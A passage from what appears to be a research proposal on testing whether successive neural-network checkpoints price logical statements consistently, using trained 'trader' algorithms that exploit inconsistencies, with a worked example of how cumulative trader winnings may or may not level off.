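A fixed list of traders could miss patterns that nobody thought of, so the researcher could also train a new trader at each checkpoint. Dragonevskiy showed on a small scale that this is possible. A small network given only prices and simple features of the wording learned to put about 75 percent of its budget on combinations that could guarantee a profit, up from about 50 percent at the start.

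The main result would be whether each trader's total winnings level off, which they may not do even if the winnings per checkpoint shrink. Suppose the prices of a statement and its negation sum to 1 dollar plus $10/n$ cents at checkpoint $n$. A trader that sells both each time has won about 52 cents after 100 checkpoints, and its winnings grow without limit. If the excess is instead $10/n^{1.1}$ cents, the trader has won about 43 cents by then but can never win more than 1.06 dollars. With realistic measurement errors, 100 checkpoints would hardly be enough to distinguish these two cases.

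The test could still measure how quickly particular traders' winnings slow down, and whether that depends on the amount of computation. LIA uses more computation to set its prices each successive day, while every checkpoint of a network uses the same amount per token. A second experiment could therefore give later checkpoints more computation before they output their probabilities.
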